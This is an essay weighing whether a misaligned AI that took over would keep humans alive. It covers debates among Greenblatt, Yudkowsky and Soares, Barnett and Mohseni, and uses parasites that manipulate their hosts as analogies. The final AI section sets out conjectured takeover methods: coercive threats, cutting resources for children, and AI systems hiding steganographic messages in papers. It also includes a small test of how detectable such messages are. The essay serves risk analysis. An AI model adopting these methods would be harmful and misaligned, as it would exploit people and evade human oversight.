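Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think Greenblatt is far too optimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim to be certain, and compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

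Their disagreement with Greenblatt is not mainly about how much an AI would give up to spare humans. An AI that collected all the Sun's light except the Earth's share would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone doesn't give him a reason to pay.

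An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which by default would leave the Earth in the dark. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that the AI would have to keep a gap in the collectors lined up with the Earth as it orbited, and aim their waste heat carefully to avoid cooking it. The AI would also start out on Earth, where the oceans could cool its computers, and leaving the oceans alone would slow it down.

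Eight billion human bodies use only about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would spare this much power only if it cared about people, or about the results of keeping them alive, more than about any other use of the power. Similarly, most people could easily afford enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, but very few put any out.

This is a good reply to those who think an AI would leave the Earth alone merely because space is so big. But it doesn't rebut Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would end up killing them. The important question is whether an AI would have that motive.

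*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI with no use for humans might still let them live, because language models learn from human writing and could pick up human attitudes. Most humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources, and models might feel similarly about people. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He accepts that a species can survive because it is liked, even after it stops being useful, as horses have.

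Yudkowsky and Soares (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, If Anyone Builds It) add that an AI's preferences would distort each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might alter people to suit its other preferences. Or it might want to give "people" what they want, but count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

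These examples are evidence that an AI that cared only slightly about people wouldn't give them a good future, but weaker evidence that it wouldn't keep them alive. People survive in several of the examples, such as in a small world where they get their cruel wishes as well as their kind ones, or under a government that enforces the values of the 2020s forever. However, Greenblatt would also count people as dead if the AI edited them enough.

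### Caring a little at any price

Another objection is that an AI might care about people and still refuse to give them a billionth of its resources. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of them would be one galaxy, with roughly a hundred billion stars. An AI that valued a living humanity as much as a thousand stars would care about people, but would still let them die to get the galaxy.

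This AI would give up only so much to keep humans alive. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would give up a small share of whatever it had, as someone might give 1% of their income to charity however rich they became. He gives an 85% chance that an AI would have a slight motive to spare humans, meaning one strong enough for it to give up what their survival would actually require. He thinks this kind of caring is fairly natural, because even people who usually weigh harms against benefits wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

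Critics reply that human behavior is a poor guide to what an AI would do. Someone who likes peaches much more than apples spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 99% of it, unless they get tired of them. An AI that never tired of what it liked best would likewise devote nothing to its lesser preferences. The fact that saving people would take few resources therefore helps only if the AI's other wants weaken as it satisfies them, or if it has something like a rule against killing people who already exist. Both are possible, but the critics are right that a slight preference for saving people would not produce either on its own.

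### Less need to harm people

Matthew Barnett argues that an AI's independence from humans could make people safer. In the discussion of his *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he points out that people become easier to kill as they lose influence, but there is also less reason to kill them. Hunter-gatherers, for example, rarely get in anyone's way today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

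This fits Greenblatt's expectation that a weaker AI would kill more people during a takeover. An AI should have the most reason to kill out of fear when people can still threaten it but can no longer stop it, and less reason once its position is secure. Some reason might remain even then, because people could build a rival AI. Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people could be much easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

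Barnett's argument bears less on harm as a side effect. Hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world and lost nearly all of it, mostly to people who wanted the land. Barnett accepts that people clear forests without meaning to harm the animals in them, but gives three reasons why humans might fare better. Humans can negotiate, trade and make agreements, even if they contribute little to the economy. They might keep up with AIs by enhancing themselves, for example by becoming uploads. And AIs might adopt a norm against harming less capable agents, because each AI could expect more capable ones to come after it. Humans similarly protect the elderly partly because most expect to be old one day.

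The third reason is the most interesting because it would give even a selfish AI a motive to spare people. But AIs could agree to protect outdated AIs without protecting humans, just as people who look after their own elderly don't necessarily look after horses. One critic also doubts that norms would hold in a society of AIs that followed them only when doing so benefited them. Human norms last partly because most people feel strongly that they are right and will go to some trouble to punish people who break them.

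The same critic thinks negotiation would help less and less. If the AIs could take everything people owned at little risk, people might have to hand over almost everything to avoid a fight. Eventually the best offer might be a painless death in return for not resisting, which would still technically leave both sides better off than a war. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much wealth that even people who were paying off extortionists could have a comfortable retirement. His reply depends on the AIs wanting to stop demanding more at some point, and he does not show that they would.

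Mohseni accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. But the AI could make them poorer without attacking anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else would give it something in return. Greenblatt considers this reason at least as important as kindness. In the simplest case, an AI that expected to meet alien civilisations might keep some humans alive in case one of those civilisations wanted humans to exist and would trade for their survival.

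A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, another civilisation that had aligned its own AI could run simulations in which a misaligned AI believes it has taken over, and reward that AI if it spares the simulated people. An AI that had really taken over a planet couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare the people there in case it would be rewarded.

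*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. The idea might work because the expected reward for sparing people can exceed what the AI gives up. Say that sparing them means giving up a billionth of its universe, and that the AI sees a 1% chance that it is in a simulation where it would be rewarded with a millionth of a universe. The expected reward is then 1% of a millionth, or ten billionths, which is ten times what the AI gives up.

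The weak point is the AI's estimate of who would reward it, and for what. Some other simulator might reward AIs for killing people, or for making paperclips. Soares has argued that decision theory will not save humanity this way. The reader who gave low odds to caring also thinks that if an AI kills us in this world, people probably survived in very few similar ones, and the survivors would have little to offer. Aliens would have to want these particular humans alive and refuse a trillion other happy beings as a substitute. That reader put trade with aliens at 5–10% and trade with surviving humans at about 1%.

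Even if the trade succeeded, people might not survive in the usual sense. If the buyers wanted humans only later, the AI could scan people's brains, store the data and let their bodies die. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival only if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

### Staying alive and living as well as before

Mohseni's model seems to contradict the idea that a tiny amount of care could be enough. It gives the AI's care as a weight, α, from 0 to 1. The AI puts weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output. When it no longer needs people, giving them the share *x_h* that restores their pre-AI payoff, *b_H*, costs it κ*x_h* of output, where κ is its capability. Leaving them this well off can be worth it only if α*b_H* is more than (1 − α)κ*x_h*, so the AI's care must be at least

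κ*x_h* / (κ*x_h* + *b_H*)

Mohseni proves that this holds no matter how the two sides bargain. With the values from the earlier example, where *x_h* was 0.25 and *b_H* was about 0.63, the AI needs care of at least 0.80 if κ is 10 and 0.98 if κ is 100. As κ grows, the requirement approaches 1, which is perfect alignment.

Greenblatt asks what it would take to keep people alive, possibly in a shelter on a ruined planet, while Mohseni asks what it would take to keep them as well off as they were before AI. In this example, keeping them that well off takes a quarter of all resources.

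The same comparison applies to bare survival. Suppose human survival takes a billionth of all resources, and the AI counts it as a human payoff of 0.1, about a sixth of the pre-AI level. The minimum care for humans that would lead the AI to let them live is then κ × 10⁻⁹ / (κ × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1).

| Capability (κ) | Care needed for pre-AI living standards | Care needed for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.0000001 |
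| 100 | 0.98 | 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.0001 |
| 100 million | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 billion | almost 1 | 0.99 |

The exact values depend on the units for the two payoffs, but over a wide range of capability, an AI could care enough about people to keep them alive without caring nearly enough to leave them as well off as before. For the AI at the bottom of the table, which would let people die to gain a galaxy, even keeping them alive takes almost perfect alignment, because a billionth of its resources is worth a great deal to it.

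The last rows rely on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which holds that as an AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. An AI that would always give up a billionth of what it had doesn't fit this premise, so Greenblatt and Mohseni also differ in how much they assume the AI wants.

Mohseni tested the premise by solving the model with and without it. Among cases where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could greatly harm people, the median care needed to keep people at their pre-AI standard was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it. The premise could also fail if technology reduced the resources people needed as fast as it increased what the AI could do with them. Mohseni doubts this could continue forever, because people will always need some land,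 food and energy.

Care also has less effect if the AI cares about a poor substitute for human welfare, such as how often people say they are happy. In Mohseni's formula, if only a tenth of the substitute reflects real welfare, care of 0.98 for the substitute has no more effect than care of 0.83 for welfare itself. The formula assumes a milder distortion than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because it treats the rest of the substitute as a constant, which never gives the AI a reason to hurt anyone.

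Some of an AI's preferences might be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, since most people can buy food cheaply but might steal it if they had no other way to eat. It recommends satisfying such preferences so that AIs don't have to bypass their developers to satisfy them. An AI with only these preferences would have little use for the Earth's sunlight once they were satisfied.

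Yudkowsky doesn't expect AIs to stay content with little energy. Companies make more money from systems that work tenaciously on hard problems, so if one company's AI were content with a single solar panel, that company or a competitor would build a more ambitious one. He also thinks that an AI trained with current methods would probably have many preferences, including at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy. His first argument, about what companies will build, is the stronger of the two, because an AI with modest wants is also less likely to take over. The AIs that do take over are therefore likely to want more than the average AI, which makes it more plausible that their goals are insatiable.

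## How do parasites keep hosts alive and working for them?

An AI that needed human labour would have to keep people alive and get them to work. Some parasites do something similar through host manipulation, a change in a host's behaviour or body that helps the parasite reproduce. They make a host carry them where they need to go, feed them instead of breeding, or live longer. Other parasites punish a host that resists.

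Odd behaviour in an infected animal isn't always manipulation by the parasite. *Host manipulation by parasites* (Cloutier, 2013), a review of the book of the same name, discusses crickets that enter water when a worm inside them must reach it to breed. The cricket may survive and be rid of the worm, so entering the water might benefit the cricket. A change in behaviour could also be a side effect of the illness that benefits neither host nor parasite.

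### Steering a host to its death

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes ants leave their nests and die where it can grow. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest, where the host species nests about 20 metres up in the trees. Infected ants come down, wander over low plants and bite into the vein on the underside of a leaf about 25 centimetres above the ground, where they always die. The fungus then grows a stalk out of the back of the ant's head and releases its spores.

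The researchers watched 12 infected ants for about 20 hours in total. Convulsions often made these ants fall, which probably keeps them from getting back to the nest. Of 13 healthy ants the researchers put on the ground, 12 soon climbed back towards the treetops and a spider ate the other. The infected ants bit their leaves around noon, so the timing may depend on sunlight, temperature or humidity.

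The fungus does all this without entering the brain. In ten ants the researchers dissected, fungal cells surrounded the brain and filled the gaps between the jaw muscles, but weren't inside the brain or the muscles. The jaw muscles had wasted, which locks the jaws and keeps the corpse attached to the leaf. *The First of Us* (Beckerson, Werner and colleagues, 2025) identified a small protein from the fungus that affects ants' behaviour, the first to be linked to the manipulation. Ants injected with it spent more time near a repellent smell, touched other ants less with their antennae and clustered less with nestmates. This could help explain why infected ants leave the colony, but it does less to explain why they later climb and bite.

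Ants quickly remove corpses from their nests, so a fungus that killed its host there wouldn't have time to produce spores. It needs the ant alive during the infection, which takes weeks according to *Mechanisms behind the Madness*, and during the walk to the leaf. After that, it needs the ant dead to produce spores. The ability to control a host therefore doesn't give a parasite a reason to keep it alive.

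### Toxoplasma and the fear of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that infects many warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats. If an infected mouse or rat lost its fear of cats, a cat would be more likely to eat it, and the parasite would reach the host it needs.

Researchers dispute whether *Toxoplasma* specifically removes the fear of cats. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) describes infected rats that approach the smell of cats but respond normally to the smell of other predators and in tests of anxiety. Such a precise change would be hard to explain as a side effect.

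*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) found a much broader change in mice. Infected mice explored more, touched an experimenter's hand instead of avoiding it, and spent more time near an anaesthetised rat, which mice normally treat as a predator. They approached the smell of a bobcat when it was the only smell present. But when they could choose among the smells of a bobcat, a fox, a guinea pig and themselves, they spent more time than healthy mice near the fox and guinea pig smells and showed no particular interest in the bobcat's.

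Mice with more cysts in their brains also behaved more unusually, which suggests that inflammation causes the change. But Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice stayed unafraid of cat urine even after they had cleared most of the parasites. These experiments used different animals, strains and tests, so the results may not conflict. Infected rodents seem to lose some of their fear of cats, at least in the laboratory, but it is much less certain that the parasite targets this fear in particular. Popular accounts often leave out the dispute. CNRS News' *Slaves to parasites* (2026), for example, presents mice's attraction to cat urine as fact.

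The evidence that *Toxoplasma* changes human behaviour is weaker still. At least a third of people carry it, according to *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection* (Akins, Furtado and Smith, 2024). Researchers have linked it to schizophrenia, suicide attempts and differences in personality. But *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?* (Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues, 2016) points out that these studies often relied on patients or on whoever was easy to recruit. People also catch the parasite from undercooked meat and soil, so infected people may have had different habits before they caught it. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* reports that infected men found the smell of cats more attractive and infected women found it less so, so the pattern isn't clear. The parasite would also gain nothing from making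 people like cats, since cats don't eat people.

### Taking reproduction and sparing survival

Some parasites keep their hosts alive and take mainly the resources that the hosts would have used to breed. Biologists call this parasitic castration.

Certain barnacles keep crabs, hermit crabs and shrimps alive and working for them. A female larva injects a tiny part of itself into the host, where it grows into a network of roots that absorbs nutrients. The parasite later pushes a sac of eggs out through the host's shell. *The bigger, the better?* (Nagler, Hörnig and colleagues, 2017) used X-ray scans to measure these parasites. The whole parasite, roots included, could be measured in one hermit crab and one shrimp. In both, its volume was about 18% of the host's, as if a 70-kilogram person carried a parasite of nearly 13 kilograms.

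Castration benefits a parasite because a host can live without reproducing. Suppose a crab gets 100 units of energy a day, needs 70 to stay alive and uses the other 30 to make eggs. A parasite could take those 30 units without starving the crab. It could therefore raise its transmission rate, β in the formula for R0, with little or no increase in the death rate, ν. Nagler and colleagues add that castration benefits parasites most when hosts live long and devote a lot of resources to reproduction.

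If virulence means any loss of fitness, castrating an animal before it has bred is as bad as killing it, because the animal leaves no offspring either way. A castrating parasite can still look almost harmless if we judge it by the death rate alone.

The bacterium *Pasteuria* castrates water fleas before killing them. Several days after infection, the flea stops reproducing and starts to grow unusually large. Cressler, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Starvation reveals the cause of infection-induced castration and gigantism*, tested where the bacterium gets its energy. They gave all the fleas the same total amount of food, but fed some every day and others at intervals of up to six days. In healthy fleas, longer gaps mainly reduced reproduction. Those fed every four days reproduced 48% less than those fed daily but were only 7% smaller. Infected fleas fed less often stopped reproducing at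 about the same age as those fed more often, but they grew less and produced fewer bacterial spores.

These results suggest that the bacterium lives on energy that the flea would use for growth. Castration redirects energy from eggs to growth, where the bacterium can use it. If the bacterium used the energy for eggs directly, fleas with less of that energy should have taken longer to become sterile. If it used the flea's general reserves, the feeding schedule shouldn't have affected the number of spores.

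A flea that becomes sterile later has more offspring but produces fewer *Pasteuria* spores. Infected fleas often lay larger clutches than healthy ones before they become sterile, apparently to breed while they still can. Castration doesn't save the flea in the end, because the parasite spreads only when its host dies.

### Ants and wasps that live longer when infected

*Temnothorax nylanderi* is an ant two or three millimetres long that nests in acorns and hollow sticks in central Europe. Some of its workers carry a tapeworm, which they get as larvae when other ants feed them its eggs. The tapeworm can become an adult only if a woodpecker opens the nest and eats the ant.

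Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021) kept 57 ant colonies in the laboratory for three years, about half of them with the tapeworm (*Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*). They marked 98 infected workers with wire, along with five uninfected young workers and five uninfected foragers in each colony, and checked on them every ten days.

| Ants | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
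| Infected workers | 52 of 98 |
| Uninfected workers in the same colonies | 0 of 285 |
| Queens of those colonies | 15 of 29 |
| Workers in colonies without the tapeworm | 3 of 280 |
| Queens of colonies without the tapeworm | 17 of 28 |

Infected workers lived about as long as queens, which can reach 20 years in this species. They survived an average of 842 days during the study, compared with 296 for the uninfected young workers. The difference in lifespan was even larger, because the infected workers were at least a year old when the study began and the young workers were ten days old.

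In a second set of colonies, the researchers recorded how often ants groomed, fed, carried or touched one another. Infected workers received more of this care than any other ants, including the queen. Their smell seems to attract it, since they didn't beg for it and ants paid more attention to glass beads coated with chemicals from infected workers' skin than to beads with chemicals from uninfected ones. Infected workers also had the metabolism and fat reserves of young ants. Nobody knows whether the extra care makes them live longer or the tapeworm slows their ageing in some other way.

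But uninfected foragers in the same colonies died at about 1.4 times the rate of foragers in colonies without the tapeworm. Caring for the infected ants may have overworked them, although their weight, fat and metabolism showed no sign of strain. The queens lived as long as other queens, and earlier fieldwork found that colonies with the tapeworm reproduced as much as those without it.

Infected workers do very little, so uninfected ants do most of the work that supports the tapeworm. If you looked only at the infected ants, the tapeworm would seem good for them. They live long lives and don't seem to lose their fertility in exchange, since their ovaries develop at least as well as those of other workers once the queen is gone.

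Beros and colleagues think the infected ants' longer lives probably benefit the tapeworm, because woodpeckers have more time to find the nest. Infected ants are also less likely to flee. The study didn't test whether longer-lived ants infect more woodpeckers, so the benefit remains a plausible guess.

The parasitic insect *Xenos vesparum* is better evidence that a parasite can prolong its host's life because it needs the extra time. It infects paper wasps, whose workers normally die by the end of summer. A male leaves its host in summer, but a female can stay inside over the winter and, in spring, release larvae that infect the next generation of wasps.

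For *A Strepsipteran parasite extends the lifespan of workers in a social wasp*, Beani, Dallai and colleagues (2021) caught workers in July and kept them in cages. By March, 22 of the 34 workers with a female *Xenos* were still alive, compared with none of the 30 with a male and one of the 21 without a parasite. Of 25 young queens caught in October, 14 were still alive. Female parasites are about twice the size of males, so if a host's lifespan depended only on how much the parasite drained from it, the hosts of females should have died sooner.

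The researchers caught already infected wasps rather than infecting wasps at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The hole that a male parasite leaves behind might also let in infections. But the pattern fits what the parasite needs, since the workers that live through the winter are the ones whose parasites need to survive it too. These wasps abandon their colony, do none of its work and don't develop working ovaries.

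### Punishing hosts that resist

Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave those birds to raise the chicks. Many of these hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. One explanation, the mafia hypothesis, is that cowbirds destroy the nests of hosts that throw the cowbird eggs out.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, tested this on prothonotary warblers in Illinois. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles, which kept out other predators. The researchers removed cowbird eggs from some nests and left them in others. They also made some entrances too small for cowbirds.

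| Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds could return | 56% |
| Never had a cowbird egg, cowbirds could enter | 20% |
| Cowbird egg left in place | 6% |
| Cowbird egg removed, cowbirds then shut out | 0% |
| Cowbirds always shut out | 0% |

The comparison between nests that cowbirds could and couldn't enter is strong evidence that cowbirds did the damage. Destroying a nest also gave cowbirds another chance to lay, because the warblers usually built a new one. Cowbirds laid in 85% of these replacement nests, compared with 36% of other nests at the same time. Nests where the researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they had left it.

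The experiment shows that accepting the egg benefits the warblers, but not that threats taught them to accept it, because they already accepted cowbird eggs and the researchers were the ones who removed them. The destruction of nests that never had a cowbird egg suggests a second motive, known as farming, in which cowbirds force a host to start a new nest so that they can lay their eggs at the right time. Farming and retaliation are hard to tell apart in the wild, and the mafia hypothesis remains controversial.

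*Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) models when retaliation would evolve. Some hosts in the model accept a parasite's egg at once, while others reject the first egg and accept one only after losing a nest. Some parasites retaliate and return to the same host, and others move on. Retaliating takes effort, so a retaliator may lay fewer eggs in a season.

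Suppose a retaliator lays 15 eggs and a parasite that moves on lays 20. The model then gives the following numbers of accepted eggs.

| Hosts that accept at once | Parasite that moves on | Retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.5 |
| Half | 10 | 10 |
| All | 20 | 15 |

Retaliation benefits parasites when most hosts resist at first but can switch to accepting. There is nothing to punish if every host accepts immediately, and if every host always refuses, parasites raise no young whether or not they retaliate.

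A host has a similar calculation to make. Let *n* be what it loses by raising the parasite's chick, *s* what it loses by having to nest again, and *p* the chance that the parasite will retaliate. If it accepts at once, it loses *n*. If it waits, it loses *n* + *s* when the parasite retaliates and avoids both losses when it doesn't. The host therefore does better to accept at once if

*p* > *n* / (*n* + *s*)

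For example, if a warbler loses one of its own young by raising the chick and two by nesting again, it should submit when the chance of retaliation is more than a third.

In the model, this leads to endless cycles. While retaliators are common, hosts do best to accept the first egg. Retaliation then no longer benefits the parasite, so retaliators become rare. Hosts can now reject the first egg with little risk, which makes retaliation worthwhile again.

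*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (2016), a later version of the model by the same researchers, adds "farmer" parasites, which destroy nests whether or not the host has resisted. Accepting an egg therefore gives no protection against them. Hosts in this model submit only if parasites aim their punishment at those that reject an egg. Hosts that submit must also be able to raise some of their own young. Hoover and Robinson note that threats shouldn't work on species that lose nearly all their own young when they raise a cowbird.

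### What an AI could do with the same methods

An AI could use steering, diversion, comfort and threat on people too. The evidence from parasites shows only that these methods can work on animals. How an AI would use them is mostly conjecture.

The online essay *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* compares people steered by AI to the zombie ants. It argues that the term "parasitic AI" should cover any system that uses people as vehicles for its own goals, whether or not the system is conscious. The main concern it raises is that flawed results could spread unnoticed through the scientific literature, because researchers increasingly use AI to write papers and reviewers increasingly use it to judge them. The essay also raises the possibility that AI systems could hide messages to each other in scientific papers.

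In one test, a model wrote short descriptions of nature in which the first letters of the words spelled out a secret message. On a measure of how unusual a text looks to language models, these scored 1.65 on average, against 0.58 for ordinary AI text. The test covered only 34 texts and one crude way of hiding a message, so it doesn't show that people could catch an AI that was trying harder. One reader objected that a capable AI could find an easier way to communicate, and that other scientists can catch mistakes in published papers. The reader thought a chatbot could do more damage by giving subtly bad advice to someone deciding which research to fund.

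The essay cites a 2024 study by Yakura and co-authors that found signs that language models influence how people speak, and people do now seem to overuse the word "delve". But this doesn't show that an AI is steering anyone, because no AI obviously gains when people say "delve". The dispute over *Toxoplasma* involves a similar problem. To show that an AI was steering people, researchers would need evidence that the change served the AI's goals in particular, and wasn't just a by-product of training it to be helpful or of people copying what they read. The chatbot personas that got users to spread them come closer to providing such evidence, but the cause is uncertain there too.

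Diversion would mean taking resources that people can keep working without. An AI could leave them enough food and medicine but take what they would have spent on research, saving or children. Spending on children would be an obvious target for an AI that expected to need human labour for only a few decades. Suppose raising a child takes one unit of resources a year for 18 years, and the adult then produces three units a year more than they consume for 40 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the adult's work is worth about 21 units when the child is born, compared with about 12 for the child's upkeep. At 10%, the work is worth about 5 and the upkeep about 8. If robots were going to replace human workers within 18 years, the child's future work would be worth nothing to the AI at any discount rate.

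An AI might therefore look after every living worker and still prevent them from having children. Humanity would die out without the AI killing anyone, and people couldn't see this coming from the death rate. They would probably resist, because most people care a great deal about having children. The AI might find it easier to make raising children very difficult, through long hours or cramped housing, than to forbid people from having them.

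An AI would benefit most from keeping workers comfortable if they were hard to replace or could do a lot of damage. It might give the technicians in its chip factories better medicine than anyone has today, while working the miners and farmers who supplied them to exhaustion. As in the ant colonies, the people closest to the AI might live longer while those who supported them died sooner. A survey of only the technicians would make AI rule look like a great success. Whether the technicians would be harmed despite being content is a separate question.

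Comfort might also make people dependent, like the chatbot user that Hu-Bolz and Stovold imagined. Dependence could help an AI keep its workers, but it could make them less useful if they lost skills the AI needed.

A threat lowers people's disagreement point (what they get if they refuse a deal), so they will accept worse terms. The cowbird models suggest that an AI would have to make punishment depend on whether people obey. If it cut off food to districts at random, obeying it would protect nobody. Obedience would also have to leave people with enough that they had something to lose by resisting. An AI that could monitor individual workers might meet both conditions better than a cowbird can. It might also avoid the cycles in the model, because people can understand a threat before anyone carries it out, and an AI can stay able to punish even when everyone obeys.

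But an AI that needed human labour couldn't carry out a threat against everyone without losing that labour. It would have to punish a few people and rely on the rest to give in. People can agree in advance to refuse together, unlike warblers, which face cowbirds one nest at a time.

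## Can exploitation turn into mutual benefit?

A parasite can keep its host alive and working without benefiting it, but some harmful relationships have turned into mutualism. The bacterium *Serratia symbiotica*, which lives in aphids, probably started as a parasite that spread between aphids and only later began to benefit them (Girard, Laÿs and colleagues, *Mutualism in disguise*, 2026). Biologists usually explain such changes by how the parasite reaches its next host.

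### Parasites that hosts inherit

A parasite can pass from a parent to its offspring (vertical transmission) or between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission). A parasite that can only spread vertically needs its host to reproduce, so anything that reduces the number of offspring the host has also reduces the number the parasite has.

Suppose that infected hosts leave *w* offspring for every one that uninfected hosts leave, and that a fraction *v* of those offspring inherit the parasite. While the infection is rare, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts is multiplied by *wv* each generation. If the parasite reduces its host's offspring by a tenth and all the rest inherit it (*w* = 0.9, *v* = 1), the ratio falls by 10% each generation, to about an eighth of its original value after 20 generations. Even a harmless parasite dies out if some offspring don't inherit it. If only 90% inherit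 it, it has to raise its host's reproduction by at least 11% to persist.

In *The evolution of barriers to exploitation*, Goodman and Ewald (2021) argue that a parasite that stops spreading horizontally will probably not start again, because more mutations can destroy this ability than restore it. Any traits it used only for infecting new hosts become a burden, so selection removes them. Its lineage will then die out unless it starts to benefit its hosts in time. Goodman and Ewald know of no case in which mitochondria or chloroplasts, which cells inherit, have turned parasitic.

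However, inheritance doesn't always align the two sides' interests. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, passes only from mothers to their young, so male hosts can't pass it on. Gerardo and Hurst (2017) note in *Q&A* that it can kill the male embryos of infected mothers.

### What experiments have found

In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (2020), Herrera, Schuster and colleagues studied a bacterium that lives inside amoebae and can spread either when its host divides or by escaping to infect new hosts. For 14 months, they let one set of infected amoebae keep dividing and removed escaped bacteria every day, so the bacterium passed almost entirely from parent cells to daughter cells. In the other set, they collected the escaped bacteria every week, threw away the infected amoebae and gave the bacteria new amoebae to infect. The bacteria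 went through about 525 generations in the first set and 560 in the second.

The bacteria that had to find new hosts became much more harmful. Amoebae infected with them grew only about half as fast as uninfected amoebae. Six hours after infection, these bacteria were also twice as numerous as the inherited kind. Amoebae with the inherited kind grew about as fast as uninfected ones, so inheritance had produced a harmless bacterium but not a helpful one.

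Most of the genetic change came from variants that already existed when the experiment began. Of 1,436 such variants, 1,161 ended up much more common in the bacteria that had to find new hosts. A population can therefore become more harmful without new mutations.

A harmful parasite can also become milder when it passes from parent to offspring. In *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus*, Pagán, Montes and colleagues (2014) used three strains of cucumber mosaic virus, which makes plants produce fewer seeds and can pass to the next generation inside those seeds. They infected five thale cress plants with each strain. From each plant they started three lineages of virus, which they passed on five times. One spread only through seeds, one only from plant to plant, and one by alternating between the two routes. They then infected plants from the original stock with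 each lineage and measured how much it reduced their seed production.

| Strain | Seed lost to the original virus | After spreading by seed | After spreading from plant to plant | After alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fny | 75% | 58% | 74% | 56% |
| LS | 76% | 60% | 78% | 62% |
| De72 | 68% | 60% | 70% | 61% |

Alternating between spreading by seed and infecting unrelated plants reduced the virus's harm about as much as spreading by seed alone, so the virus could become milder while still infecting unrelated plants. The drop in harm was not statistically significant for the De72 strain.

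The plants evolved too. In plants descended from five generations of infected parents, the viruses that spread by seed reduced seed production by only 28–35%. But these plants also became less resistant to the original viruses. And even the milder viruses were far from mutualistic. In these plants, the Fny strain reduced seed production by about a third and infected about 22% of the remaining seeds, so *wv* was about 0.67 × 0.22, or 0.15. If this strain could spread only by seed, it would soon have disappeared from a wild population.

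The third experiment started with a virus that already helped its host. M13 is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It infects *E. coli* without killing it, and daughter cells usually inherit it. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, were surprised to find that infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones in their laboratory trays. They then moved the bacteria and phages to fresh trays 20 times, with 18 populations for each treatment. At each move, they added new uninfected bacteria to make up 0%, 1%, 50% or 100% of the bacterial population, depending on the treatment.

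The phages that met the most new hosts still helped their hosts, so horizontal transmission does not always favour harm. In populations where the phages could spread both horizontally and vertically, infected bacteria evolved to grow faster than bacteria that had evolved without any phage. Where the researchers added no new bacteria, they could recover the phage from only 3 of the 18 populations.

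But the phages that spread both ways had become harmful to the original strain of bacteria. They did well with the bacteria they had evolved alongside, which suggests that those bacteria had adapted to them. Gerardo and Hurst point out that a host adapted to a microbe may do worse without it, even if the microbe never helped the host's ancestors.

Comparing people's lives with life before AI helps us judge whether AI benefits them, because it avoids mistaking dependence for benefit. After 50 years of relying on AI doctors, people might die in large numbers if the AI vanished, yet still be worse off than people were before AI existed.

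### Benefits without inheritance

*The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits* (Shapiro and Turner, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show that horizontal transmission can favour helpful microbes when whatever helps a microbe reach new hosts also helps the hosts. For example, each generation of bobtail squid gets glowing bacteria from seawater, and brighter bacteria are better at colonising the squid. The squid may be rejecting dim bacteria, or the same genes may affect both brightness and the ability to colonise.

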